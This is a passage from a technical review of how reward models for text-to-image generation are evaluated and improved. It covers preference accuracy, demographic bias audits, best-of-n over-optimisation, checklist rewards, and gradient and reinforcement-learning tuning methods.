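HPSv2 comes within about a point of HPSv3 at predicting human choices, but it can't distinguish "above" from "below". UnifiedReward is almost seven points worse than HPSv3 at predicting preferences but slightly better on the visual tests. Preference accuracy is a poor guide to visual understanding, so a developer who wants the generator to follow instructions has to measure both.

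A reward built on a capable vision-language model still needs testing after preference training, because that training can make it less accurate. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, whether each picture in the visual tests was a good image of the caption. It averaged 89.4%, 12.9 points above HPSv3. They treat it as HPSv3's starting point and attribute the gap to preference training. I would not rely on that figure, because *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends HPSv3, gives HPSv3's starting point as the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may be a difference between the two releases. Su and colleagues' controlled experiment is more convincing. The smaller model Qwen3-2B averaged 85.4% before preference training and 78.4% after training on ImageReward's comparisons alone, and its accuracy on position fell from 91.2% to 73.2%.

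Most of the test's images are ordinary photographs or simple rendered scenes, so it can miss other ways that a generator's output confuses a reward. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test closer to real use. Each of its 365 pairs contains one image generated from a correct prompt and one from an altered prompt, and people checked every pair. The images in a pair can differ in attractiveness as well as layout, which partly restores the shortcut of judging by attractiveness. This test also covers vision-language models that answer "the first image" or "the second image". Because the order of the images can sway such answers, the test presents each pair in both orders and averages the two accuracies. Any reward that compares two images in one query needs the same precaution.

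### Images from the generator to be tuned

Most preference datasets contain images from older generators, and a reward may score the output of a newer one differently. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), give a reason to expect trouble from rewards based on matching text and image. They approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ I(image; prompt) / √(I(prompt) × I(image))

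where I(image; prompt) is the information that the image and prompt share, and the other two terms are the information in each. Once a picture shows everything in the prompt, further texture, lighting and background add to I(image) but hardly at all to the shared part. The score then falls as the picture gets richer. This is a heuristic, because CLIP compares the directions of two vectors and doesn't measure information, but it makes a testable prediction.

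To test its general claim that preference rewards mark down high-quality images, the team used three images per prompt. Two came from Pick-a-Pic, where a person had preferred one to the other. For the third, a language model wrote a more detailed version of the prompt and a strong generator produced the picture. CLIP ranked the preferred Pick-a-Pic image above the rejected one 64.3% of the time, but ranked the third image above the preferred one only 52.8% of the time. The same two rates were 64.6% and 58.0% for ImageReward, 74.8% and 75.4% for PickScore, and 67.0% and 71.6% for HPSv2. The claim therefore fits CLIP and ImageReward in this test, but not PickScore or HPSv2.

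Even for those two, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main text describes no human vote on the third image, which is ranked first because of how it was made. Someone who typed a short prompt might not want all the added detail. The team's new reward, trained on such triplets, ranked the detailed image first in 100% of cases but matched human choices between the two Pick-a-Pic images only 64.7% of the time. This gap suggests to me that the detailed images share some recognisable look that the reward learned to detect.

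*HPSv3++* avoids this problem by collecting human choices between images from one strong generator, Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image made six images per prompt, and annotators compared pairs of them separately for appearance and for fit to the prompt. Such pairs are well suited to testing a reward because reinforcement learning also compares images that one generator made from the same prompt. HPSv3 matched the human choice in 74.5% of the appearance pairs and 73.3% of the prompt-fit pairs, only slightly below its 76.9% on its own test set.

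These figures probably overstate HPSv3's accuracy, though. The developers discarded every annotator label that conflicted with the predictions of both HPSv3 and a large vision-language model. This reduced the appearance pairs from 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-fit pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If this rule accounts for the whole reduction and applied equally to the test pairs, counting the discarded labels as disagreements would lower HPSv3's agreement with the annotators to about 53% on appearance and 48% on prompt fit. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, so its real accuracy lies between those figures and the published ones. Developers should not test a reward on labels they used it to filter.

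*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) examined PickScore on 307,772 images from four strong generators. It compared PickScore with GenEval 2, which checks each object, number, attribute and relation in a prompt separately. PickScore's standard deviation was under 5% of its mean, against 18% to 23% for GenEval 2, and Yu and Lu conclude that the reward is saturated. A narrow spread doesn't prove this, because a reward has no natural zero and common training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt. It is more telling that PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked two images of the same prompt in the same order only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time. On these generators, PickScore is nearly useless for telling which image has the right objects in the right places. It may still predict which image people find more attractive, which GenEval 2 doesn't measure.

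The safest version of this check is to generate a few hundred pairs of images with the base model, on the intended prompts, and ask people to choose between them. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the reward's agreement with people is a little over two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a reward that does no better than chance but too large to separate two rewards that differ by a point or two.

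### Who appears in the highest-scoring pictures

A reward can pass all these checks and still give higher scores to images of some groups of people. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested for this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), using sets of matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They scored every image in a set against the same prompt and used regression to estimate how much race and gender predicted the score. The test needs no preference votes, because a reward that measured only image quality and fit to the prompt should score the matched images about equally.

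HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as one containing the word "dishonest". An association between positive words and favoured groups therefore doesn't explain their rankings. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt, did show that association, ranking White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

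The largest gender gaps appeared for occupations. The rewards tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation, according to US labour statistics. In a substantial number of mostly female occupations, however, they scored men higher, and the reverse did not happen in mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller for pictures that showed a uniform or a workplace. The team acknowledges that the images are not perfectly matched, because some differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

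Small gaps in score matter because optimisation enlarges them. To show this, the team used ReNO, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise to raise the reward. They searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, and then optimised that noise. The table averages the results for images that initially showed Asian, Black and Latino people.

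| Score being raised | Non-White images that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Fine image detail (control) | 20% |

The last row is a control that increases fine detail and isn't trained on human preferences. It is needed because noise found by searching may produce a more typical image after any disturbance. About a fifth of the images changed in this way under the control, so PickScore added almost nothing, while HPS and ImageReward added a great deal. The classifier that assigned race uses CLIP's image encoder, which could bias individual figures, but the gap between HPS and the control is too wide for that to be a likely explanation.

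PickScore failed in another way. When the prompts specified the person's gender, optimising PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest rise for any reward. Yet PickScore had the least racial drift among the rewards trained on human choices, so the audit has to cover content as well as demographics.

Some of these tendencies may reflect what the annotators preferred. If so, the reward predicts their preferences correctly, and the error is in assuming that the people who will use the generator share them.

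### Best-of-n as a rehearsal

All the checks so far test the reward on images that someone has already collected. Best-of-n sampling generates n candidates per prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it optimises on a small scale without any training. The tester raises n and asks people whether the selected images get better or worse.

The three-image example shows why this can catch flaws that a random sample misses. Only one base image in a thousand is flawed, but the faulty proxy always picks a flawed image when the candidates include one.

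| n | Chance that the winner is flawed | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.45 | 0.32 |

The proxy looks excellent at n = 16 or 64, but at n = 256 nearly a quarter of the winners are flawed. A person looking at the winners for 20 prompts would almost certainly notice the flaws.

Kim and colleagues ran this test at the same three values of n, with 90 prompts from TIA2. The images selected by BLIP-2, a general vision-language model used as a reward without training on human choices, got worse as n rose. BLIP-2 was also the weakest reward at the top of the ranking in TIA2, with an average precision at 5 of 0.57 on counting prompts. The other rewards generally chose better images, but some of ImageReward's selections showed objects only partly in the frame, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at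 higher n.

These observations come from a handful of sample images. The team also collected human ratings of the selected images, but those ratings compare TextNorm, its own corrected reward, with the other rewards at each n. Comparing one reward's choices from 256 images with its choices from 16 would reveal over-optimisation, but the ratings don't include that comparison. A tester can make it by generating 256 images per prompt, treating the first 16 and the first 64 as the smaller draws, and showing people the reward's top choice from each draw side by side without saying which is which. Every candidate reward can score the same images, so they need to be generated only once.

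Automatic checks can replace human judges for some purposes. Su and colleagues used GenEval's object checks to evaluate the images that each reward picked from up to 50 candidates. With the generator SD-Turbo and 50 candidates, their own reward reached 64.5% and the next best reached 62.4%. But such checks would miss most of the artefacts in Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, because an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of them.

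It is possible to calculate how much optimisation the rehearsal represents. Let u be the fraction of the base model's images that score below the winner. With no ties, u has the density n × u^(n−1), and the KL divergence between the winners and the base model's ordinary output is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a divergence of 1.8 at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64 and 4.5 at n = 256. Because the growth is logarithmic, a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 images per prompt. A tuning run can reach a larger divergence than is practical to test this way, so a reward that fails at n = 256 is unsafe to optimise hard, and passing shows only that it is safe up to a divergence of about 4.5.

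### Errors outside any test set

Like every fixed test, best-of-n can also find only errors that the base model's own images reveal. Suppose a tester examines 3,000 base-model images and finds no overrated ones. At the usual 95% confidence, this shows that such images make up less than about one in a thousand of the base model's output. In the three-image example, one in a thousand was enough to ruin the generator. Training can also reach images that the base model would practically never have made, especially when it follows the reward's gradient, which points to the change that raises the score fastest, even if that change is too specific for random sampling to produce.

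A reward's behaviour can change during the run even though its weights do not. *HPSv3++* reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores among images of the same prompt shrank from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning. This happened partly because the images became more alike, so the drop does not prove that HPSv3 became less accurate. It does show that HPSv3 was soon ranking a different population of images from the one it had been tested on.

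The best evidence on how well a reward's test score predicts the result of training comes from language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the language models trained with those rewards. Low scores roughly identified the worst rewards, but rewards scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Results were markedly worse when the reward had been built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from a different range of prompts. A benchmark cannot detect such a mismatch because it gives a reward the same score whichever model it will later train.

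## Improving the reward

A developer whose reward fails such tests can collect more human choices, train a different network, correct the scores afterwards, or add a second reward for whatever the first one misses. The amount of labelled data needed varies widely. One recent project used about 5 million votes, while a small corrective reward needed only about 200 labelled images.

### More votes, from newer generators

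PickScore and HPSv2 each learned from fewer than a million choices, mostly between images from generators that are now several years old. Arena, a public leaderboard, keeps collecting new choices from users, who compare images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Like PickScore, the model learns a single score, but it starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, instead of CLIP.

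Ban and colleagues discarded votes from careless voters and votes on low-quality prompts. They also altered every training image at random, changing its brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifting its hue slightly and adding faint pixel noise. The recorded vote stays the same, so tiny differences in contrast or grain, which a generator can easily exploit, become useless for predicting it. The protection is probably limited, since a tuned generator can push saturation far beyond 5%. The team did not train a comparison model without the vote filtering or the alterations, so nobody knows how much either contributes.

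They did vary the number of votes, saving the reward model after about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000. They used each version, together with the checklist scores described below, to tune FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, then compared the tuned generator's images with the base model's. The tuned generator won 53.7% of these comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added only 3.5.

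The first of those gains is hard to interpret. Each training update used about a thousand votes, so the version with 10,000 votes had only about ten updates. It may have performed worse because of too little training as much as too few votes, and a developer with 10,000 votes could train on them several times.

The prompts used for tuning need filtering too. When the team tuned on 100,000 unfiltered user prompts, the result was 3.6 points worse than with 10,000 strictly filtered ones. The filter removed requests to edit an existing picture, very short prompts, and prompts that depend on obscure names.

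### Checklists and a veto

When the team tuned FLUX.2-dev on the Arena reward alone, the score kept rising, but the images followed their prompts less and less faithfully, and even the best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons with the base model. With a single score, a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object, so the team added checklists.

A language model wrote yes-or-no questions about the requested content for each of the 10,000 training prompts, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. For example, the questions for a colouring page included whether the image contains skulls and whether the skulls are tiny. If there are no skulls, the answer to the second question automatically counts as "no". During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for each image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

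This checklist rewards only the presence of things, so it can encourage clutter. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After tuning on a preference reward and this checklist, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist therefore covers unwanted content. Its questions include whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of objects that the prompt did not request. It applies only to the 3,140 prompts that a language model classed as strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with "no background". The prompt "cat in red moccasins" is open-ended, so the checklist does not penalise extra detail. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched the language model's in 89.5% of cases.

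The preference score and the two checklist scores have different scales. The team subtracts each score's average over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and adds the results with equal weights.

The team then examined 205 failures of a generator tuned in this way and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled lettering that nobody had requested, and the other was photographic realism where the prompt had named another style, such as a storybook illustration. For each exploit they wrote a detector, which is again a question for Qwen3.6-27B. The lettering detector needs only the image itself. The realism detector compares it with the base model's image for the same prompt, because it is hard to say from one picture whether it is too photographic. When a detector fires, it vetoes any credit from the preference score:

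vetoed score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the rescaled preference score, and v is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. When a detector fires, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 is unchanged. An image that avoids the exploit gets no bonus. Tuning can still favour images that evade a detector, but they gain no more than the preference score they would otherwise have lost.

Finally, the team averaged the weights of two tuned generators, one trained with the veto and one without. The table shows how often each version beat the base model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, with either the Arena reward or PickScore as the preference score.

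| What the training reward contained | Arena reward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Requested-content checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted content on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus unwanted content on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| All of these, plus the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
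| All of these, with a bonus for passing the detectors instead of a veto | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the generators with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The requested-content checklist contributes most, adding 8 points to the Arena reward and nearly 12 to PickScore. The unwanted-content checklist has to be used selectively. Applying it to every prompt with PickScore gave worse results than leaving it out, and flat white replaced harmless background detail.

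Removing the veto changes the overall win rate by only about one point, well within the margin of error of 2.5 points. But it changes which images fail. Out of 1,000 prompts, the generator trained without the veto clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the one trained with it on 234, but both lost on only 92. The small overlap is probably why averaging the two generators' weights helped. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run with the veto gave only 64.4% and 56.1%.

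Rewarding images for passing the detectors worked much worse than using the vetoes. With the Arena reward, applying the vetoes without first checking that they suited the prompt lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. With PickScore, skipping this check made no difference.

These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from a single random seed and from the best of five checkpoints, chosen with the same judge on the same prompts. The gain from the unwanted-content checklist with the Arena reward was 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge, but 0.4 points with a second judge, GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from another collection, the gain was 0.7 points with Gemini as the judge. The benefit of this checklist is therefore uncertain. The harm from the detector bonus is better established, since that version also lost to the base model on the other collection, winning 46.7% of comparisons.

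The strongest evidence for the whole system comes from blind human votes on Arena, where FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, this means the tuned generator should beat the base model about 60% of the time. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose by about 20 points, but this gain is less certain because the new rating has an error of 13 points. The voters come from the same public that supplied the reward's training data, so the result shows that the system suits Arena's users, though other groups may have different tastes.

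The checklists make training take a lot of computation. Each training round for FLUX.2-dev produced 1,152 images, so a model with 27 billion parameters had to answer up to about 21,000 questions per round on requested content alone. The run used 32 GPUs.

### Larger reward models

A larger network can also learn more from the choices it is given. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, tested this with reward models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each model receives the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and is asked whether one image is better than the other. The reward is the probability that the model's next word is "yes". During tuning, one of the two images is a reference, chosen beforehand from up to 16 that the untuned generator made for the same prompt.

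Human evaluators checked whether images showed the main elements of 240 prompts, with a maximum score of 100. The table also gives each reward's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training data and on pairs from other public datasets.

| Reward model size | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, other data | FLUX.1-dev after tuning | Seedream 3.0 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
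| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

For Seedream, ByteDance's own generator, nearly all of the gain came from the larger reward models. FLUX.1-dev got more than half of its gain from the smallest reward model, and increasing the reward model from 8 billion to 26 billion parameters added only 0.6 points. The same increase added 3.2 points for Seedream and 1.8 for a version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters. A larger reward model therefore seems to help most when the generator is also large, although this comparison covers only three generators.

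Some changes that took fewer resources helped about as much. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written explanations of why one image was better raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The score also depended on the reference images, and was 83.6 with the best two of 16 candidates and 80.6 with the worst two. Replacing an ordinary scoring head with the model's probability of answering "yes", and adding a reference image, raised the score by only 0.9 points for Seedream and 2.2 for FLUX.1-dev.

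Wu and colleagues also say that their large reward models resolve reward hacking, but their evidence is indirect. They tracked how much the reward varied late in training, taking low variation as a sign that the generator had settled on uniform images that all score highly. The variation almost vanished with the small reward models but stayed wide with the 26-billion-parameter model.

Low variation in the reward can have other explanations. The reward is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so if a small model gives almost every image 0.99, its rewards will vary little however different the images are. Rewards would also vary little if a generator really did beat its reference on every prompt. The rewards also come from different networks, which may spread their scores differently over the same images. A better test would score images from all the runs with one common measure, or ask people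 to judge the images' variety and appearance. The human scores in the table show that tuning with larger reward models made images match their prompts better, but the evaluators were checking content, which the reward's instructions also emphasised, so they would not have recorded a loss of visual quality.

The team tunes the generator by backpropagating through the whole reward model, so using one with 26 billion parameters adds computation to every update.

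### Scoring images before they become pixels

Most current image generators remove noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture. A reward such as HPSv3 takes the picture as input, so training by backpropagation has to run the decoder and then a large vision-language model, and pass the gradient back through both.

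*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with DiNa-LRM, a reward that scores the latent directly. It adds a small scoring network to the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which already process latents. Compared with HPSv3, it cut peak memory per tuning step by 51% and reward computation by 71%.

Those layers learned to process noisy latents, so the team also trains the reward on noisy ones. They add the same noise to both images in a pair and keep the human label. Noise hides detail, and the formula makes the predicted preference less certain as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1:

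P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(2 × (2t² + 0.01)))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into almost 100%. Suppose image a scores half a point higher than image b. With no noise, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is over 99.9%. It falls to 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8.

Training with noise made the reward much more accurate on unfamiliar data. A version trained only on clean latents had an accuracy of 74.4% on HPSv3's test set, whose training data it shared, but only 59.2% on HPSv2's. Using random noise levels and the formula above barely changed accuracy on HPSv3's test set, at 75.0%, but raised it to 82.1% on HPSv2's. Ban and colleagues' image alterations rest on a similar idea, so this result gives some reason to expect them to help too, though the noise here is far stronger.

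Averaged over four test sets, DiNa-LRM reached 71.5%, against 74.8% for HPSv3. Combining features from three noise levels raised its average to 72.5%. Versions built on Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, both several times larger than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, did worse, averaging 70.2% and 69.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the useful features in larger generators may be spread over more layers, which they lacked the computing power to search. Using 20 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of 12 did raise the average to 72.8%.

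Generators can still over-optimise DiNa-LRM. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose with the reward early in tuning but stalled or fell in long runs. By step 780 of one run, the generator was adding people who were not in the prompt and drifting towards an anime style. Because DiNa-LRM scores latents, it may also miss flaws that appear only in the pixels. It works only for generators that share the same latent space, so a developer who switches to a generator with a different decoder has to train a new reward model.

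### Comparing a prompt with its near misses

Kim and colleagues, who built the TIA2 test, improved existing rewards without retraining them. Their method, Kim and colleagues explain, treats a score as trustworthy only if the same image scores clearly lower for similar prompts with a different meaning. For a prompt c₀ and near misses c₁ to cₘ, the corrected score of image x is

TextNorm(x, c₀) = exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) / [exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) + exp(r(x, c₁)/τ) + … + exp(r(x, cₘ)/τ)]

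The result is always between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference between prompts counts. Suppose the user asks for two dogs, the only near miss is "three dogs", and τ is 0.2. The raw scores below are invented.

| Image | Raw score, "two dogs" | Raw score, "three dogs" | TextNorm score, "two dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph of two dogs | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Well-lit photograph of three dogs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.18 |

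The raw reward is higher for the picture of three dogs because it is better lit. TextNorm reverses the ranking because that picture matches the wrong prompt better than the right one. A distant prompt such as "an abstract painting" would hardly change the result, because both pictures would score very low on it.

The choice of near misses is therefore critical. PickScore's average AUROC on TIA2 was 0.764 without correction, 0.780 with near misses from a language model, and 0.641 with random prompts. A correction can also go wrong on a single prompt. For "one automobile", the AUROC was 0.94 for ImageReward, 1.00 for PickScore, and 0.08 for the full TextNorm method, which combines the two. Such extreme values probably mean that very few of the 50 images were bad, but they are still a reason to check important prompts individually.

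Most of the improvement came from combining two rewards. Kim and colleagues apply TextNorm to ImageReward and PickScore separately, then compute

combined score = average − λ × variance

In this formula λ is the weight of the penalty, not the reward weight in the tilted distribution. If the two corrected scores are 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.9 and the variance is zero. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so with λ = 1 the combined score is 0.34. An image therefore scores lower than the average when the rewards disagree. With this combined score, the AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.822. The team tuned τ and λ lightly on TIA2 itself, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

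For the human evaluation, Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts. Three annotators compared sets of four images from the tuned generator with sets from the base model and from generators tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. The outcome depended on the training method:

- With supervised tuning on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on fit to the prompt. Image quality was similar or slightly better.
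- With reinforcement learning, its advantage on fit to the prompt was larger still, but image quality was worse than in the comparison sets.

The team suspects that quality fell because the method's settings came from the labels of TIA2's annotators, who had judged mainly fit to the prompt. A more direct explanation is that the formula cancels the part of the score that depends only on the image, because that part contributes the same factor to every term, as in Su and colleagues' caption test. The correction removes the advantage of the well-lit picture, as intended, but it also removes any reward for good lighting. Quality can fall only a little in supervised tuning on a fixed set of the base model's own images. It can fall much further in reinforcement learning, which keeps generating new images.

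If this explanation is right, better labels would not solve the problem. A developer would have to add a separate score for appearance, and Kim and colleagues propose combining objectives for fit and quality. The method also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, because each reward has to score every image once for the prompt and once for each near miss.

### A small reward for artefacts

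To make up for the artefacts that common rewards miss, Hong and colleagues built a supplementary reward from only about 200 images, some with artefacts and some without. They did not train a network on them. Instead, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the instruction given to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so that its answers separated the two groups better. The resulting ArtifactReward asks whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is

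p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

On the 202 artefact pairs it gave the clean image the higher score 80% of the time, against 68% for the best existing reward.

The team then tuned Janus-Pro-1B on five rewards, with and without ArtifactReward, and evaluated the images with WISE, a benchmark that scores consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. In the table, ORM is a fine-tuned vision-language model that scores how well an image matches its prompt. T2I-R1 is an existing combination of four rewards, including HPS.

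| Training reward | Realism, without and with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, without and with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case, while aesthetics fell only in the three runs that included HPS. Training on HPS tends to produce vivid, over-saturated pictures, so part of its aesthetic gain may have come from the same look that ArtifactReward scores as unrealistic. Even in those runs, aesthetics remained well above the base model's 0.38. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for product photographs but may not be for fantasy posters.

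WISE's overall score weights consistency seven times as heavily as aesthetics, and realism twice as heavily. The score rose in all five runs, from 0.359 to 0.380 for HPS. A user who cares mostly about aesthetics would rank the HPS runs in the opposite order.

### When rewards correct each other

Adding a second reward helps only if it correctly scores the images that the first one gets wrong. In the three-image example, the faulty proxy gives flawed images a score of 3, when their true value is −2. Suppose a developer averages this proxy with a second reward that scores ordinary and better images correctly, and tunes with reward weight λ = 3.

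| Second reward's score for flawed images | Average score | Share of flawed images | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the same error) | 3 | 73.7% | −1.29 |
| 0 (no different from an ordinary image) | 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.61 |
| −2 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.68 |

Averaging does not help if the second reward has the same error. If the second reward is correct, the average is the same as the repaired proxy, which is safe at any reward weight. A second reward that does not detect the flaw dilutes the error and looks almost as good as a correct one at λ = 3, but flawed images still have the highest average score. This second reward only raises the reward weight at which they overtake the better images, from 2.3 to about 9.2.

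A variance penalty works only where the rewards disagree, so it does not help against an error they share. If a flawed image scores 3 under both of two rewards, the variance is zero and no penalty applies.

Combining HPS and Grounding DINO is close to the middle case. On most artefact pairs, the detector scores both images about the same, so the ranking depends on HPS, which is no better than chance. Tuning on both gave steadier results than tuning on either alone, but the artefacts still appeared.

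Ban and colleagues combined two rewards that do correct each other. Training FLUX.2-dev on their Arena preference reward alone brought it only level with the base model, and training on their requested-content checklist alone made it much worse, washing out detail and dropping requested styles. Trained on both, it won 58.9% of comparisons. The Arena reward penalises washed-out pictures and the checklist penalises missing objects, so the model gains less from either exploit.

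The same team tested a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's own score, with object and lettering checks in two of its five stages. The model trained with this recipe won only 29.0% of comparisons with the base model, fewer than the model trained with PickScore alone. The three main rewards all build on CLIP and may share its errors, but the recipe also uses a different training schedule, so we can't tell from this result how much any shared errors lowered the win rate.

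### Choosing which rewards to keep

When rewards conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Ba and colleagues' Pareto-guided method (ICML 2026) replaces fixed weights with targets for each prompt. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Suppose three images score (8, 5), (6, 9) and (5, 4) on two rewards. The first two dominate the third, but neither dominates the other, so they form the Pareto front.

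Before training, Ba and colleagues generate a set of images for each prompt and find the set's front. During training, they use optimal transport to match the scores of new, dominated images to points on the front, minimising the total squared distance. Training then moves each image's scores towards its matched points. In the example, an image with scores (7, 4) would mostly move towards (8, 5), which it can reach by improving a little on both rewards. A weighted sum would push it in the same direction whatever its scores were.

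The method also removes rewards during training. Ba and colleagues measured how well four rewards predicted human preferences on two datasets. They classed CLIP (60.3%) and HPS (72.9%) as weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) as strong. They argue that a weak reward is more likely to respond to superficial features that merely accompany quality, so a generator can raise its score without making better images. When they tuned on CLIP alone, there was almost no sign of conflict between the rewards at step 100, but by step 400 CLIP's score had risen by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

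A generator is hard to recover once it has collapsed, so the team collected examples of early collapse for each reward. GPT-4o compares new images with a summary of the signs in these examples. If it detects a mild collapse, the system drops the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Once only strong rewards remain, the method rebuilds the front from the tuned generator's output instead of using a fixed set of images, so the targets can rise as the images improve.

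The full method had a win rate of nearly 80% in human evaluations. This supports the method as a whole but does not show that dropping weak rewards caused the high win rate.

The division of rewards into strong and weak is also open to doubt. The same research group produced both the ICT reward and Pick-High, one of the two datasets. The group's earlier results suggested that a reward may count as strong here largely because it recognises one kind of detailed picture.

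Low average accuracy is a poor reason to discard a second reward. The requested-content checklist made FLUX.2-dev much worse when Ban and colleagues used it alone, yet it was the most valuable addition to each of their two preference scores. A developer choosing a second reward can learn more from how well each candidate ranks the pairs that the first reward gets wrong. A candidate that ranks most of those pairs correctly is worth adding even if its accuracy elsewhere is mediocre. If it fails on them too, even with a high average accuracy, the generator can still exploit the first reward's errors.

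## Choosing how, and how far, to optimise

Even an improved reward has errors, and the tuning method affects how soon a generator learns to exploit them. For any given reward, a developer still has to choose an algorithm, how to constrain it, and when to stop tuning.

### Following the gradient or reinforcing samples

Reward-gradient methods attach the reward model to the end of the generator and treat the two as one network. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published alongside ImageReward, starts from random noise and denoises it until a randomly chosen step near the end. It then predicts the finished image in a single step, scores the prediction, and calculates how each of the generator's weights affected the score. It adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score, then starts again with a new prompt.

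Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, finishes the image before scoring it, then traces the gradient back through the last K denoising steps. Gradients tended to explode when traced through all 50 steps, and K = 1 gave the most reward per unit of computation. Every step uses the same weights, so adjusting them for the last step changes the earlier steps too. A faster variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times, removes it each time, and uses the extra gradients. It learns about twice as fast as ReFL.

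In DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues, each denoising step includes some randomness, so the step that the generator took has a known probability. The estimated direction of improvement is

average of [reward × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)]

This formula uses the gradient of the generator's own probabilities. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts an average reward, so that below-average images become less likely. It also limits how much one update can change any step's probability.

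Flow-GRPO extends this to flow models, whose ordinary sampling has no randomness after the starting noise. It adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity to keep the distribution of images the same. It also generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's average.

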